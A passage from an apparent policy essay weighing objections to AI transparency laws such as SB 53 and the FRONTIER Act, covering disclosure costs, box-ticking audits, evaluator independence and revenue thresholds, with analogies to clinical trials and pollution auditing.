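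Raw data would let outsiders recalculate such figures, but would often contain live test questions, customers' details or instructions for an attack. One compromise is to publish the numbers and the method without the sensitive content. ISED wants evaluators to state the purpose of a test, how they measured the result, the exact model version and settings, the uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but its true ability could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

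If Anthropic had met that standard in August, it would have shown readers a range that extended past 2 without revealing any training method.

### The objection from cost

Disclosure takes staff and lawyers, and may help competitors. Developers have sometimes played down these burdens. In its response to a draft report for California's governor, Anthropic called well-designed transparency "low-cost, high-impact". When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said the law would formalise what it and many other frontier companies already did.

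This is a fair reply to the complaint about cost, but it also suggests that the law requires little that is new. The law mainly stops careful companies from quietly dropping a practice when it becomes inconvenient, as Myriad did, and makes other companies adopt it. Publishing the number of test attempts or the wording of a survey takes little effort. Sharing training methods with rivals would hurt a developer commercially, which is why existing laws let developers redact trade secrets.

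Economic theory supports the AI Futures Project's worry that developers would run fewer tests if they had to publish all the results. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a drug company that must publish everything it finds runs fewer studies of side effects. Requiring developers to run certain tests and publish the results would address this problem for known dangers. It would work less well for new dangers, since a regulator can't require a test that nobody has invented. Developers might keep looking for new dangers if they could at first report exploratory research in confidence.

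### The objection from box-ticking

A developer can satisfy many transparency laws with documents that reveal little. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a developer writes its own safety framework and must then follow it. It is therefore harder to show that a company broke its framework if it promised to "consider appropriate safeguards" than if it promised a specific test before every release. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having the Commerce Department set minimum contents for frameworks.

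Compliance with clinical trial registration has also been poor. In the COMPare project, Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had not correctly reported the outcomes their researchers had named in advance, even though the journals had endorsed rules against this. The checkers could catch the discrepancies only because the registrations were public, which suggests that disclosure rules can be useful even when they are poorly followed.

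Audits can become a formality when auditors compete for customers. Dranove and Jin note that a car inspector may pass a failing car because a reputation for leniency brings in customers. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock's prediction that self-certified AI auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators of the largest developers, ban financial ties and withdraw licences from evaluators who do poor work, but it would still let each developer choose its own evaluator. California's new law, SB 813, is weaker because, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, it sets up official recognition for evaluators but does not require developers to hire one.

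An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom factories had chosen and paid as usual, and the factories cut their pollution. The same method could also be used for AI, although judging a frontier model is much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney and few firms could do it. A regulator could start by assigning two or three qualified evaluators in rotation.

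### The objection from size

Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most. A cost of $5 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. Large firms may therefore welcome a law that their smaller rivals struggle to meet, and a rule meant to limit concentrated power could increase it. Clinical trial data support this worry, since DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors running many trials were far more likely to comply than those running few.

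Lawmakers have used thresholds to place the most demanding requirements on large developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act uses three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must report incidents and publish basic information about each model it releases. Developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI must also have safety frameworks and annual audits. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also undergo regular assessment by a licensed evaluator. A start-up that builds on another company's model would have no duties under the act.

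The thresholds protect small businesses well, but they leave out the kind of company whose private knowledge should worry people most. The framework and audit requirements apply only to developers that exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds. An independent laboratory could spend $20 billion on AI and still be exempt if it sold almost nothing and used its best model only for its own research. If it never released the model, it wouldn't have to publish a report on it either. The Commerce Department couldn't close this gap by regulation, because the bill allows it to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. Congress could close it by applying the requirements to any developer that spends enough, regardless of revenue.
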